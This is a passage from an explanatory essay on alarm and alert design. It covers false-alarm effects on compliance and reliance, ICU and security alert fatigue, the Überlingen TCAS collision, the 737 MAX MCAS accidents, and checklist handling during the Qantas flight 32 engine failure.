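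False alerts mainly reduce compliance, so people start to answer late or not at all. Misses mainly reduce reliance. After an alert fails to sound during a real fault, the supervisor goes back to watching the gauges and has less attention for other work.

The two effects overlap. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had students track a target while an imperfect automated aid helped them monitor a system. Missed faults seemed to reduce only reliance, while false alerts reduced both compliance and reliance and harmed overall performance more.

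An experiment with student pilots led to nearly the opposite advice. The pilots complied less with traffic alerts as false alerts became more common, but they did better at their other task. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* concludes that a higher rate of false alerts can be justified because missing conflicts is harmful, and finds benefits from a setting with four false alerts for every miss. The advice may differ because some false alerts take longer to dismiss than others. A pilot who can dismiss one by glancing at a traffic display can tolerate many.

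### How people respond when they can check

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, tested what people do when they can't tell which alarms are true. They gave 138 students a demanding computer task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to the reliability of the alarms, answering about half of the alarms when half were true. Most of the rest answered nearly all or nearly none.

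Matching is a poor strategy when all the alarms look alike, even though it feels reasonable. If 75% are true, a person who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time. A person who answers 75% of them at random is right only 62.5% of the time, because they ignore a quarter of the true alarms and answer three-quarters of the false ones. For the pump, matching would mean answering 15% of the alerts and ignoring about 76 of the 90 true ones.

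Supervisors can often check an alarm against other information. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-Making and Response Strategies in Interaction with Alarms*, tested how much this helps in four laboratory experiments with 256 participants. In the first, participants couldn't check the alarms, and when half or fewer were true, most participants left a significant number unanswered. In the second, participants could look at the underlying data before responding, and they were much less likely to ignore alarms. In the third, checking took more effort, but participants still did it. In the fourth, a heavier load from other tasks reduced the benefit.

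The fourth result is the worrying one for cascades, because they bring extra work at the same time as the alerts. It suggests making checks quick enough to do under pressure, for instance by placing the raw reading next to the alert. The participants were laboratory volunteers and nothing serious depended on their answers, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a control room or a hospital ward.

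Earlier research suggested that people also tend to shift their own judgment toward an aid's diagnosis by less than they should. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) tested that model.

### False alerts in hospitals and security teams

The monitor study in San Francisco covered all 461 patients in five intensive care units during March 2013. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, including silent text messages. Of these, 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms of six types against the stored recordings and patient records and found that 88.8% were false.

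One patient, whose heart signal was weak in most of the traces, supplied 45% of the checked alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms would still have been false, so the main finding holds. The rate varied a lot by type of alarm. About 32% of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping, were false, compared with 97% of those for one kind of slow rhythm. A nurse who judges every alarm by the average false alarm rate will take the fibrillation alarms less seriously than they deserve.

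Many of the true alarms needed no treatment. Drew and colleagues confirmed 502 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes deadly rhythm, but 334 came from one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Of the other 168, only 12 lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines call for treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. Nurses therefore had to find the 12 alarms that needed urgent action among 3,861 of this type. The researchers examined only moments when an alarm sounded, so the 88.8% figure doesn't show how many dangerous rhythms the monitors missed.

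*Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* (2021) cites studies with similar rates, in which 86% to 99.5% of monitor alarms were false. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) used video to time nurses' responses and found that nurses responded more slowly if, in the previous two hours, they had heard more alarms that needed no action. That fits a loss of compliance, although nurses with many alarms may also have been busier. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers still don't know how strongly the number of alarms affects alarm fatigue, or agree on how to measure it.

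Security analysts, who watch an organization's computers for intrusions, report much the same problem, but the evidence is weaker. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21. The figure in the title reflects what practitioners said about their tools, not a check of sampled alerts like the one the nurse scientists did.

The interviews are more useful than the number because they show that many of the alerts analysts called false were correct reports of unusual but legitimate activity, such as an administrator running a scan. These are nuisance alerts, so a more accurate detector wouldn't remove them. The analyst needs to know what is normal in that organization.

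In a later survey, published in 2023 by Vectra AI, a company that sells security tools, security teams reported an average of 4,484 alerts a day. They said they couldn't deal with 67% of them and judged 83% to be false. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) repeats these numbers and describes how a sailor monitoring a submarine's computer network could be overloaded in the same way. A detected break-in would appear in the same list as a notice about old printer software and faults that never clear and can't be fixed at sea. The paper predicts that the sailor would learn which types of alert are usually harmless and close them unread.

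Closing alerts of any one type unread is reasonable when very few of them are true, but it is dangerous because the rare true alert looks exactly like the false ones, and people are generally bad at spotting rare targets.

### When there is no time to check

Some alerts leave no time to confirm them. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft by radio. At cruising altitude, it warns the pilots of another aircraft about 48 seconds before the two would be closest. At about 35 seconds, it orders a climb or descent, which the pilots should begin within five seconds.

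If both aircraft have a collision avoidance system, their computers coordinate opposite directions, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". A pilot who stops to confirm the command loses time and disrupts a plan the other aircraft is already following. Looking at the traffic display doesn't help much, because it is too imprecise for choosing a maneuver.

Following a false command usually does little harm, since the designers expected a typical deviation of 300 to 500 feet. The stopping threshold is the probability of danger above which breaking off does less harm on average than carrying on. It is therefore very low, and pilots should obey even if they think a collision is unlikely.

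On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was handling both planes while also guiding a late arrival into another airport from a second screen ten feet away. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert on his radar. It had also disabled the main telephone line, so a German controller who saw the danger couldn't reach him in three attempts.

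BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigators, gives the sequence from the recorders in both cockpits.

- 50 seconds before the collision, TCAS warned both crews of traffic.
- At 43 seconds, the controller began telling the Tupolev to descend quickly because of crossing traffic.
- At 36 seconds, as the Tupolev's pilot pushed the nose down, TCAS ordered that crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's captain obeyed.
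- At 33 seconds, a copilot on the Tupolev, who had no official duties on the flight, pointed out that the system said "climb". The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down.
- At 30 seconds, the Tupolev's pilot pulled back on the controls, and the descent stopped getting steeper.
- At 29 seconds, the controller repeated his order. Two seconds later, the pilot pushed forward again.
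- At 13 seconds, the Boeing's crew reported that they were descending on a TCAS command. The controller was busy with the other arrival.
- At 8 seconds, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb faster, and the copilot again said that it was telling them to climb.

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people died. If both crews had followed TCAS, they would have missed each other.

The controller's second order may have convinced the Tupolev's crew, but it was no more informative than the first. Like a second alert from the same sensor, it came from the same source: a person who had the same picture of the traffic and didn't know what TCAS had ordered. The crew even had a hint that his picture was wrong, because he placed the other aircraft to their right and the copilot could see it on the left.

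Both crews were doing what their companies had taught them. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, explains that the Tupolev's manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one. In its guide for pilots, the TCAS manufacturer called the system a backup to air traffic control but also told pilots to follow its commands. The Boeing's operator had based its manual on clearer advice from the FAA.

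A conflict between a controller and TCAS had already nearly caused a collision in January 2001, when a Japanese controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew obeyed even though TCAS was instructing them to climb, while the other aircraft was descending on its own TCAS command. The pilots saw each other and swerved in time, but the maneuver seriously injured nine people on the 747. Japan's recommendations to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets aviation standards, arrived a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

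ICAO adopted stronger rules in March 2003, effective November 27 of that year. Under these rules, according to guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, pilots must follow the TCAS command even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and tell the controller immediately. The crew therefore doesn't have to work out which source is right in the half-minute before a possible collision.

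### Whether pilots follow the rule

Pilots do not always follow collision-avoidance commands, even though the rule is clear. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of European radar data to examine 1,176 initial commands that lasted at least eight seconds. According to FlightGlobal's coverage of the study's first edition, after eight seconds pilots had correctly followed 38% of the commands, had not followed 24%, and were flying in the opposite direction in 33%.

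The eight-second figures are harsher than they should be. Pilots have five seconds to react, and a level aircraft then needs 3.1 seconds to reach the required rate of descent, so a pilot who did everything right could fail the test by a tenth of a second. The radar data also updated only every four seconds. Compliance was much better at 12 seconds, but Drozdowski and Michalski report in *What's Going On Up There?* that pilots were still flying almost a third of the commands incorrectly. They didn't investigate why.

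Nuisance alerts may be part of the reason. About 64% of the commands told pilots to level off, typically when an aircraft is climbing fast towards its assigned altitude with another aircraft just above. The pilots usually intend to level off anyway, so the command may seem pointless. Kuchar and Drumm warned in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007) that false alarms could lead pilots to lose trust in the system and ignore it. Airbus describes one function that reduces the number of commands in busy airspace and another that helps the crew fly the ones that remain.

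### When two alerting systems disagree

Four years before Überlingen, *White Paper on Multiple Independent Alerting Systems* (Kuchar, 1998) described the danger of one system commanding a climb while another commands a descent. The paper was about automated systems, not human controllers. Aircraft had long carried separate alerts for separate hazards, such as an engine fire or nearby terrain, but manufacturers were beginning to install several alerts for the same hazard.

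Kuchar described three ways to run two systems that overlap. Both can monitor the same hazard at once, which gives redundancy but may leave the pilot to decide which to believe. One can switch off while the other takes over, for example during a landing on parallel runways, or each can monitor different aircraft. The second and third reduce contradictions but create awkward handovers, in which a threat can seem to vanish because the new system evaluates it differently.

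He also considered what the systems tell the pilot to do. They can't issue opposite orders if only one gives commands and the other describes the situation. If both give commands, somebody has to decide beforehand which has priority, and in 2002 the aviation industry had not done this consistently for TCAS and controllers.

Lixia Song and Kuchar developed these ideas into a mathematical model in *Dissonance between multiple alerting systems. I. Modeling and analysis* (2003). They use "dissonance" to mean that two systems indicate different levels of threat or recommend different actions. The two main causes are that the systems' sensors may give different readings, or that their logic may lead to different conclusions about the same situation.

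Two alerting systems can disagree even when every sensor is perfect, because their logic differs. Suppose one sounds when a collision is 40 seconds away, and the other when another aircraft is within five miles. If the two aircraft are closing at ten miles a minute, the first system sounds when they are almost seven miles apart, before the second. If they are closing at two miles a minute, the second sounds two and a half minutes before the collision, long before the first. Both systems are working correctly, but a pilot who doesn't know both rules may conclude that one has failed.

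Making alerts independent also makes them disagree more often. With two independent alerts on the pump from earlier, exactly one sounds at about 9.6% of checks, and both sound at about 1.1%. The supervisor therefore sees them disagree about nine times for every time they agree that there is a fault. Connecting both to the same sensor would end the disagreements, but the second alert could then no longer confirm the first.

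Most of those disagreements are harmless, so designers need to find the ones that aren't. In her doctoral thesis, Song (2002) modeled how the situation changes over time to identify the disagreements that can lead to disaster. She applied the method to TCAS and a proposed system that would resolve conflicts between aircraft earlier, and worked out limits on the maneuvers the new system could recommend without clashing with TCAS.

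*Dissonance between multiple alerting systems. II. avoidance and mitigation* (Song and Kuchar, 2003) extends the analysis to ways of preventing conflicts and reducing their effects. The method requires a precise description of both systems. Engineers can describe two pieces of software that precisely, but not a controller's judgment on a busy night, so a fixed order of priority was a more practical remedy after Überlingen.

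## Finding the cause behind many alerts

When several alerts arrive together, the supervisor has to find their common cause, which may not appear in any of them. This happened on October 29, 2018, when Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with a faulty sensor on the left side of its nose. The sensor measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and read about 20 degrees too high. If the real angle gets too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls.

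Several systems on the aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, used the sensor's reading. The main signals reached the two pilots in this order, counting in minutes and seconds from the moment the nose wheel left the runway:

- 0:00. The captain's control column began to shake, which warns of an approaching stall. It kept shaking for most of the flight.
- 0:09. The first officer reported a message that the two airspeed readings disagreed.
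- 0:37. He reported a second message, about altitude. The captain's display showed 340 feet and his own showed 570.
- 1:58. As the flaps finished retracting, the aircraft began trimming itself nose-down and went on for ten seconds.
- 2:25. A voice warned of low airspeed, although the captain's display showed 306 knots.
- 2:42. The first officer mentioned an alert from the system that controls how heavy the controls feel.
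- 4:52. The nose-down commands returned after a break, and they kept returning until the end.

The aircraft hit the Java Sea at about 11:19, killing all 189 people on board.

The nose-down commands came from software called MCAS, which Boeing had added to improve the MAX's handling at high angles of attack. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that a high reading from either of the two sensors could set MCAS off, but only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the pilot trimmed the nose back up and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

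The crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, and MCAS stayed off. They then retracted the flaps, without any discussion on the voice recorder, and MCAS reactivated. This pattern was their best clue, but they could not recognize it because neither the aircraft's manual nor their training mentioned MCAS.

The pilots were working on the airspeed problem instead. The first officer spent more than a minute looking for the checklist for unreliable airspeed, then read it out while the captain undid each nose-down command. The airspeed readings were unreliable, but that did not explain the nose-down commands. Ten minutes after takeoff, the captain handed over the controls. The first officer's corrections were too short to undo the commands, and the aircraft dived about a minute later.

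### The same fault on two other flights

A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before and landed safely. Their captain compared the two pilots' displays, decided that his own was wrong, and gave the first officer the controls. He then checked both displays against a third, standby instrument, which confirmed that his was wrong. When the aircraft kept trimming itself nose-down, he treated this as a separate fault, a runaway stabilizer, and used two switches to cut power to the motor that moves the stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. A few minutes later he turned the power back on, but the trimming restarted almost immediately, so he cut the power again for the rest of the flight.

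He had worked out what to do without finding the cause. After landing he reported the airspeed, altitude and control-feel alerts. He didn't mention the switches, or the shaking column, which he thought the other problems had caused. The sensor had caused all of them, and the shaking was the most direct sign of the fault. The next crew took off in the same aircraft the following morning.

On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Its left angle-of-attack sensor had jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right one. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports that the captain's airspeed reading dropped from 170 to 156 knots and the bar that guides the pilot's pitch moved to 10 degrees below the horizon.

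This crew had better information, because after the first accident the FAA had described the repeated nose-down trimming and told pilots to cut power to the electric trim and leave it off. The crew discussed the cutout switches after the second nose-down command, and the flight data suggest that they used them. But the nose was still trimmed down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the recorder shows two brief trim commands that should have been possible only with the power on. Five seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down again. The crew had apparently identified the right system, but only after it had made the aircraft hard to recover.

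### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing had pilots fly a simulator in which MCAS activated when it shouldn't. They saw the trim wheel turning, felt the column grow heavier, and noticed the nose dropping. The NTSB found that Boeing had simulated only the stabilizer's movement and not the failures that could cause it, such as a bad sensor. The column therefore didn't shake, and the speed and altitude readings didn't disagree. The accident crews had to recognize the same problem among several others.

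Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognize the unwanted movement, immediately trim against it, and follow the memorized procedure for a runaway stabilizer if it continued. On that basis it rated the hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic". That rating set the safety requirements for everything that supported MCAS. The crews of the three flights each responded differently, and none did what Boeing had assumed.

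The investigations were still open when the NTSB published this analysis, but its criticism of the tests relies on Boeing's own account of them. Boeing's assumptions also agreed with FAA guidance, so other aircraft might have the same weakness.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to have manufacturers repeat these assessments, taking into account all the alerts that a fault could set off, for the MAX and every other airliner certified in the US, and to tell foreign regulators about the problem. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots' responses and to write those methods into its rules. Finally, it asked the FAA to set standards for, and then require, cockpit tools that show pilots which action comes first when several alerts are active.

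### The rules since the accidents

In 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which included a new safety standard for cockpit alerts and a deadline. The 737 MAX 7 and MAX 10 did not have approval by the end of 2022, and Congress waived the deadline for them, according to Air Freight News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10*. The law granting the waiver also required two changes to every MAX at Boeing's expense, according to Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX*: a third source of angle-of-attack data and a switch to silence unwanted stall and overspeed warnings.

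With only two sensors, a computer can detect a 20-degree disagreement but can't tell which sensor is wrong. With a third source, it can reject the one that disagrees, unless two of them fail in the same way. The switch addresses the more basic problem of noise by letting pilots silence the stall warning. On the Lion Air flight that landed safely, the control column shook for about 96 minutes, so loudly that the captain found it hard to communicate. But a pilot has to be sure that a stall warning is false before silencing it.

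The timetable in FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) starts with the approval of the MAX 10. The FAA (2026) approved the MAX 7 on August 3, after requiring updates to its flight-control software and alerting system. It approved the MAX 10 on October 20, according to Centre for Aviation's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026). New MAX aircraft must therefore have both changes from October 2027, and existing ones from October 2029. Most of the MAX aircraft now flying may not get them for some time, although Boeing has already added protections to MCAS itself.

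AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* calls the MAX 10 the first airliner certified under the full requirements of the 2020 act, although Congress had waived the deadline for the alerting standard. The standard applies to designs submitted for approval on or after December 27, 2020, so it will probably reach most cockpits slowly.

Bill Quashnock, Boeing's deputy chief pilot for the 737, said in *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) that pilots with an angle-of-attack problem currently have to run through an extensive checklist and that the new system will make this much easier. Airlines had not yet flown with the system then. It deals with one fault that the industry now knows very well, whereas the NTSB wanted tools that would help with any confusing set of alerts.

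### Where to start looking

A supervisor with several linked alerts can start with the earliest one, start with the most urgent one, or look for a single fault that would explain them all.

The earliest alert may not identify the fault, even though a fault comes before its effects. An alert sounds when a measurement crosses a limit, and the faulty part may have no alert of its own. In *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*, Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues simulated a refinery column that separates lighter hydrocarbons from heavier ones. In one scenario, the pump that returns cooled liquid to the top of the column degrades. The first alarm, after 24 seconds, is for a high temperature at the top of the column. The second is for rising liquid in the drum that the pump should be emptying. More alarms follow for temperatures further down the column,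 but none refers to the pump.

Even the complete order of alarms may not identify the cause. In the same simulation, a loss of the hot oil that heats the column produces the same sequence of alarms as a fouled heater. An operator can tell them apart by checking the oil flow, which has no alarm. A loss of cooling water likewise produces the same sequence as a fouled condenser, but the plant has no measurement that distinguishes them, so the researchers accepted either answer.

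Starting with the most urgent alert makes sense when delay is dangerous, since it may keep the system safe while someone looks for the cause. But designers rank alerts assuming they are true. A stall warning, which pilots normally respond to by lowering the nose, rightly outranks an altimeter disagreement. On the MAX, the stall warning was false and MCAS was already pushing the nose down, so the standard response would have made things worse.

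Better ranking would also leave many other problems untouched. Mumaw, in *Analysis of alerting system failures in commercial aviation accidents*, examined 46 accidents and serious incidents and found that alerting had failed in some way in 42 of them. He counted 54 failures in all:

| How alerting failed | Number |
|---|---|
| No alert for the hazard | 17 |
| Crew did not notice the alert | 11 |
| Crew did not understand it | 6 |
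| Crew chose the wrong action | 16 |
| Crew gave it too low a priority | 0 |
| Crew carried out the right action poorly | 4 |

Mumaw selected events that had gone badly, so the table can't show how often alerts work. He also studied particular hazards, such as stalls and approaching terrain, rather than cascades themselves, so priority may matter more than his count of zero suggests. But in two of his three cases of unreliable airspeed, the crew knew they had an airspeed problem and still did not get to the right checklist.

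When several alerts occur together, a single cause can be more likely than separate faults, even if that cause is rare. Suppose that two unrelated faults each occur on one flight in 10,000. Both will occur on the same flight about once in 100 million flights. A single fault that explains both alerts and occurs once in a million flights is 100 times as likely. On flight 610, the left and right instruments showed different speeds and altitudes, and only the captain's control column shook. One bad source on the left would explain all of this.

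To find such an explanation, however, the supervisor has to know how the systems are connected. The Lion Air crew could not have deduced the role of a piece of software they had never heard of. A supervisor who has a good explanation for most of the alerts may also force the rest to fit, as the operators at Three Mile Island did with the hot pipe. If there are two faults, the supervisor may then miss the second.

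Finding the cause also takes time. In 2009, an Air France Airbus crashed in the Atlantic after its airspeed probes became blocked. French investigators concluded that the failure messages, which appeared one after another, did not let the crew diagnose the problem quickly or connect it to a procedure. The NTSB saw a similar difficulty in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

Operators can combine these approaches by making the system safe, looking for a shared cause when there is time, and then testing the explanation. The Lion Air captain who landed safely did much of this. He used the standby instrument to confirm that he was right to distrust his own display, and he found that the trimming was still there when he turned the power back on. This was better evidence than another look at the same displays, although restoring the power briefly brought back the danger. He could do it fairly safely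 because the aircraft was under control and he could cut the power again at once.

Designers can do part of this work in advance. *Alerts and Cues on the Flight Deck* (Berman, Kochan and colleagues, 2017) describes an "umbrella message", which replaces several alerts that share a cause. When an engine fails, for example, one message about the engine replaces separate messages about its generator, hydraulic pump and air supply. As with suppression by plant state, this works only for links the designer knew about, and the software has to identify the cause correctly. The MAX had a message for disagreement between its angle-of-attack sensors, but it was not available on the Lion Air aircraft. The message would have pointed to the sensors, and its maintenance tasks were the ones that could have fixed the fault.

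### Whether better alarm systems improve diagnosis

In an experiment published in 2000, Singer and Dekker tested how well pilots handled multiple failures with different warning systems. Reitsma, Fucke and colleagues cite it in *Taking a Closer Look at Flight Crew Handling of Complex Failures* as evidence that difficulties arise especially when a failure involves interconnected, automated systems.

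The Nuclear Regulatory Commission report *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance*, also published in 2000, describes a test of whether crews diagnose better with fewer alarms or with alarms in a clearer layout. Brookhaven National Laboratory and its partners ran the test with six two-person crews of professional operators in a full simulator of a nuclear plant at Halden, Norway. Each crew completed 16 trials, one simple and one complex scenario for each of eight versions of the alarm system.

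The versions differed in how they displayed alarms, which alarms they filtered out, and where they put the less important ones. They displayed alarms on fixed tiles, on tiles combined with a list of messages, or within the diagrams of the plant. The software removed no alarms, only nuisance alarms, or both nuisance and redundant alarms. Removing nuisance alarms cut the total by about half, and removing redundant alarms as well cut it by about three-quarters. The less important alarms went either to a separate low-priority screen or to a list that operators could open on request.

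Every crew detected the disturbances and dealt with them effectively, whichever version they had. The researchers found few significant effects on the plant, the operators' tasks, their workload or their awareness of the situation, and those effects tended to depend on how complex the scenario was.

The operators' opinions differed much more. They preferred the heaviest filtering because it made important alarms easier to find and understand, and they did not identify anything important that it had removed. They also wanted to be able to look up the hidden alarms when confirming an event.

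The researchers considered whether a flaw in the test had hidden differences between the alarm systems and concluded that it had not. They thought the results were similar because all the systems were well designed and the operators had enough other information to adapt. That is plausible, but a study of six crews could easily have missed a moderate effect, and crews who succeed every time have little room to improve. The study is reasonable evidence that skilled operators can do without three-quarters of their alarms, though it only weakly supports the idea that removing them improves diagnosis.

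Adhitya and colleagues tested a different kind of help on the simulated refinery column. Their software, Early Warning, predicted alarms an average of 28 seconds before they sounded. Sixty-one chemical engineering students diagnosed faults with and without it, in random order, and the researchers counted two tasks per student in each condition. A correct diagnosis scored 1, a wrong one in the right area of the plant 0.5, and anything else 0.

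The students took an average of 124 seconds to give a diagnosis with the predictions and 144 without them, a statistically significant difference. They gained about 20 seconds from a head start of 28 seconds, which suggests that they began sooner but did not reason any faster. Their average accuracy was 0.65 with the predictions and 0.70 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

The most accurate third of the students scored 0.94 with and without the predictions, but were 15 seconds faster with them. The least accurate third fell from 0.46 to 0.29 with the predictions. This drop may not recur, because the researchers grouped the students afterward by these same scores and the lowest group had only 20 students. If it does, earlier information mainly helps people who already know how to use it. More than 77% of all the students said the warnings were helpful, but such a preference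 is again weak evidence of accuracy.

The students had little or no industrial experience, and they chose from a list of six possible faults and "none of the above", which an operator in a real plant doesn't have. The result is most likely because the students got the same information, only sooner. A high-temperature alarm doesn't reveal a failing pump any better if it arrives half a minute early. Knowing the hot-oil flow in the same simulation would have helped more than any prediction in telling the alarm's two possible causes apart.

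### Failures that produce no alert

A cascade can also have steps that no alert reports. Reitsma and colleagues, three of them from Delft University of Technology and one from Boeing, studied ten incidents in which an aircraft system failed and caused serious trouble later in the flight. For each incident they listed what the aircraft could no longer do, or could do less well, and checked whether anything in the cockpit showed it. They did this both for the immediate effects and for the ones that developed later:

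| What failed first | Incidents | Immediate effects shown | Later effects shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several functions at once | 2 | 51% | 51% |
| Electrical power | 2 | 100% | not given |
| Hydraulic power | 2 | 100% | 82% |
| Fuel distribution | 4 | 100% | 2% |

In the two incidents with several failures, about half of the affected functions gave the crew no sign of a problem. Crews were surprised to find that they couldn't control an engine or that reverse thrust didn't respond on landing. One crew couldn't tell from the displays that a fire-extinguishing system had stopped working.

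The 51% figure comes from only two incidents, chosen for their severe consequences, so it doesn't apply to failures in general. The 100% for fuel also reflects a lenient standard, because any sign in the cockpit counted. In three of the four fuel incidents there was no alert, and the crew could detect the leak only by comparing the fuel on board with the flight plan. In one of the cases studied, an Air Transat Airbus in 2001, messages about engine oil distracted the crew from routine checks like this one. The aircraft ran out of fuel over the Atlantic and landed in the Azores without engine power. Another crew, whose aircraft had a specific message for a fuel disagreement, handled their leak without difficulty.

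A cause is harder to confirm when some of its effects trigger no alert, because supervisors often reject an explanation if an expected alert is missing. Suppose a suspected aircraft fault would certainly disable a particular function. If the cockpit alerts the crew to that loss 98% of the time, a missing alert cuts the odds of the fault to a fiftieth of what they were. If it does so only 51% of the time, a missing alert roughly halves the odds, and the crew should keep the fault in mind.

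Finding the cause doesn't reveal all of its effects. When an engine on an Airbus A380 burst in 2010 and damaged other systems, the crew took 50 minutes to establish what no longer worked. Most cockpit messages report the state of a part, such as low pressure in a hydraulic system, so the crew must work out how this affects steering, braking or range. Reitsma and colleagues interviewed five experienced flight instructors and found that crews can often identify these effects by talking through each remaining phase of the flight and asking what will be different. A crew that does this may realize that the aircraft needs a longer runway while there is still time to choose one.

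## Following checklists when several apply at once

An emergency checklist usually covers a single failure. A cascade can bring up a dozen checklists within seconds, and the supervisor then has to decide which to do first, whether any conflict, and whether there is time for them all. The most detailed evidence comes from airliners, because their software now finds the checklists and puts them in order.

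### How an electronic checklist works

Pilots used to look up every failure in a paper handbook, and on many aircraft they still do. On newer aircraft, a sensor detects the fault, a message appears, and the software brings up the matching checklist. *A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist* (Linskens, 2020), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, describes the two main designs. The Boeing 787 shows the checklists in a menu, ordered by urgency and by how recently each message appeared, and the pilot chooses which to open. Airbus's system, ECAM, shows messages and actions together on one display and sets the order itself.

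If a step says to switch off a pump, the software senses the position of the switch and marks the step complete. The pilot ticks off the steps that no sensor can detect. Some steps ask a question, such as whether a message is still showing, and the answer determines which later steps apply.

When designers know that one failure will cause another, they can suppress the second failure's message and add any steps that failure requires to the first failure's checklist.

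The arrangement works well if the aircraft has one fault, its sensors are right, and no checklist undoes the work of another. As a small example of steps that undo each other, Linskens notes that some checklists tell the pilot to turn a switch off and later to turn it back on. The software would then treat the earlier step as incomplete and keep returning the pilot to it. Boeing's software prevents this by marking the earlier step as overridden.

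The designers could write that rule because both steps were in the same checklist. Conflicts between checklists are much harder to foresee. *Factors Affecting the Use of Emergency and Abnormal Checklists* (Burian, 2014), a NASA study, examined 11 sets of checklists that seven North American airlines used on five types of aircraft. Each set contained between 162 and 383 checklists, which gives 13,041 possible pairs in the smallest set and 73,153 in the largest. The checklists in most pairs have nothing to do with each other, but nobody can test every pair, let alone every group of three.

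Designers accept this partly because they expect multiple failures to be very rare. US rules require any failure that would prevent a safe landing to be "extremely improbable", which means it happens no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Burian thinks this standard explains why none of the 11 sets had a checklist for losing all hydraulic power. But a single event can cause several failures at once.

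Some checklists are also written as if the crew had plenty of time. In January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 lost thrust in both engines soon after takeoff and came down in the Hudson River less than four minutes later. A crew in that position needs what Burian calls an opt-out gate, a step at which they stop trying to restart the engines and prepare to land. Five years after the accident, she found no such gate in any of the checklists for a double engine failure. Some had no steps for a crew that couldn't restart either engine.

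### Qantas flight 32

ATSB's *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), the final report from Australia's transport accident investigators, shows how one event can invalidate the usual assumptions. In 2010, four minutes after Qantas flight 32 took off from Singapore with 469 people on board, a turbine disc broke apart in one of the Airbus A380's four engines, and the debris damaged about 650 wires. One fragment cut a bundle of wires in the left wing, and another cut a bundle under the fuselage that contained the backup wires for some of the same systems.

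The crew heard two bangs, and ECAM began to fill with messages about the engines, hydraulics, electrical power, flight controls, brakes and fuel. The captain confirmed that he was flying the aircraft and told the first officer to start the procedures on the screen. He kept flying, mostly using the autopilot, while the others worked on the failures. The crew was unusually large because the cockpit also held a second officer, a check captain in training and another check captain who was supervising him.

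The aircraft was controllable and had ample fuel, so the crew decided to circle near the airport while they went through the messages. They asked air traffic control for about 30 minutes to do this. The initial procedures took about 50 minutes, during which the crew often reviewed the remaining fuel and their decision to stay in the air.

Some of the steps gave confusing results from the start. The first message reported an overheating turbine, and its procedure required the crew to reduce the engine to idle and watch it for 30 seconds. During the wait, the first officer saw a fire warning for a second or two. The screen then returned to the overheat message and restarted the 30-second wait, and the crew shut the engine down.

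The crew judged the damage to be serious and fired one of the engine's two extinguisher bottles, but no confirmation appeared. They tried again, then tried the second bottle, and still got no confirmation. Investigators later found that only one of the two bottles had lost its function, so at least one of the missing confirmations was probably misleading.

As part of the engine-failure procedure, the crew also started transferring fuel between tanks. Later, the second officer went into the cabin and saw fuel streaming from the left wing in a trail about half a meter wide. When more fuel messages appeared, the crew chose not to start more transfers because they did not know whether the fuel system was intact. The investigators' list of the damage supports this decision, since a tank was leaking and many of the system's valves and pumps no longer worked.

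After working through the procedures, the crew assessed how the failures would affect the landing. They couldn't dump fuel, so the aircraft would be about 41 tonnes over its maximum landing weight, and its brakes were weaker. They had trouble with the landing-distance software at first because so many systems had failed, but they established that the runway was long enough. They tested how the aircraft handled before leaving the holding pattern, and again each time they changed its configuration for landing. The aircraft stopped about 150 meters from the end of the runway.

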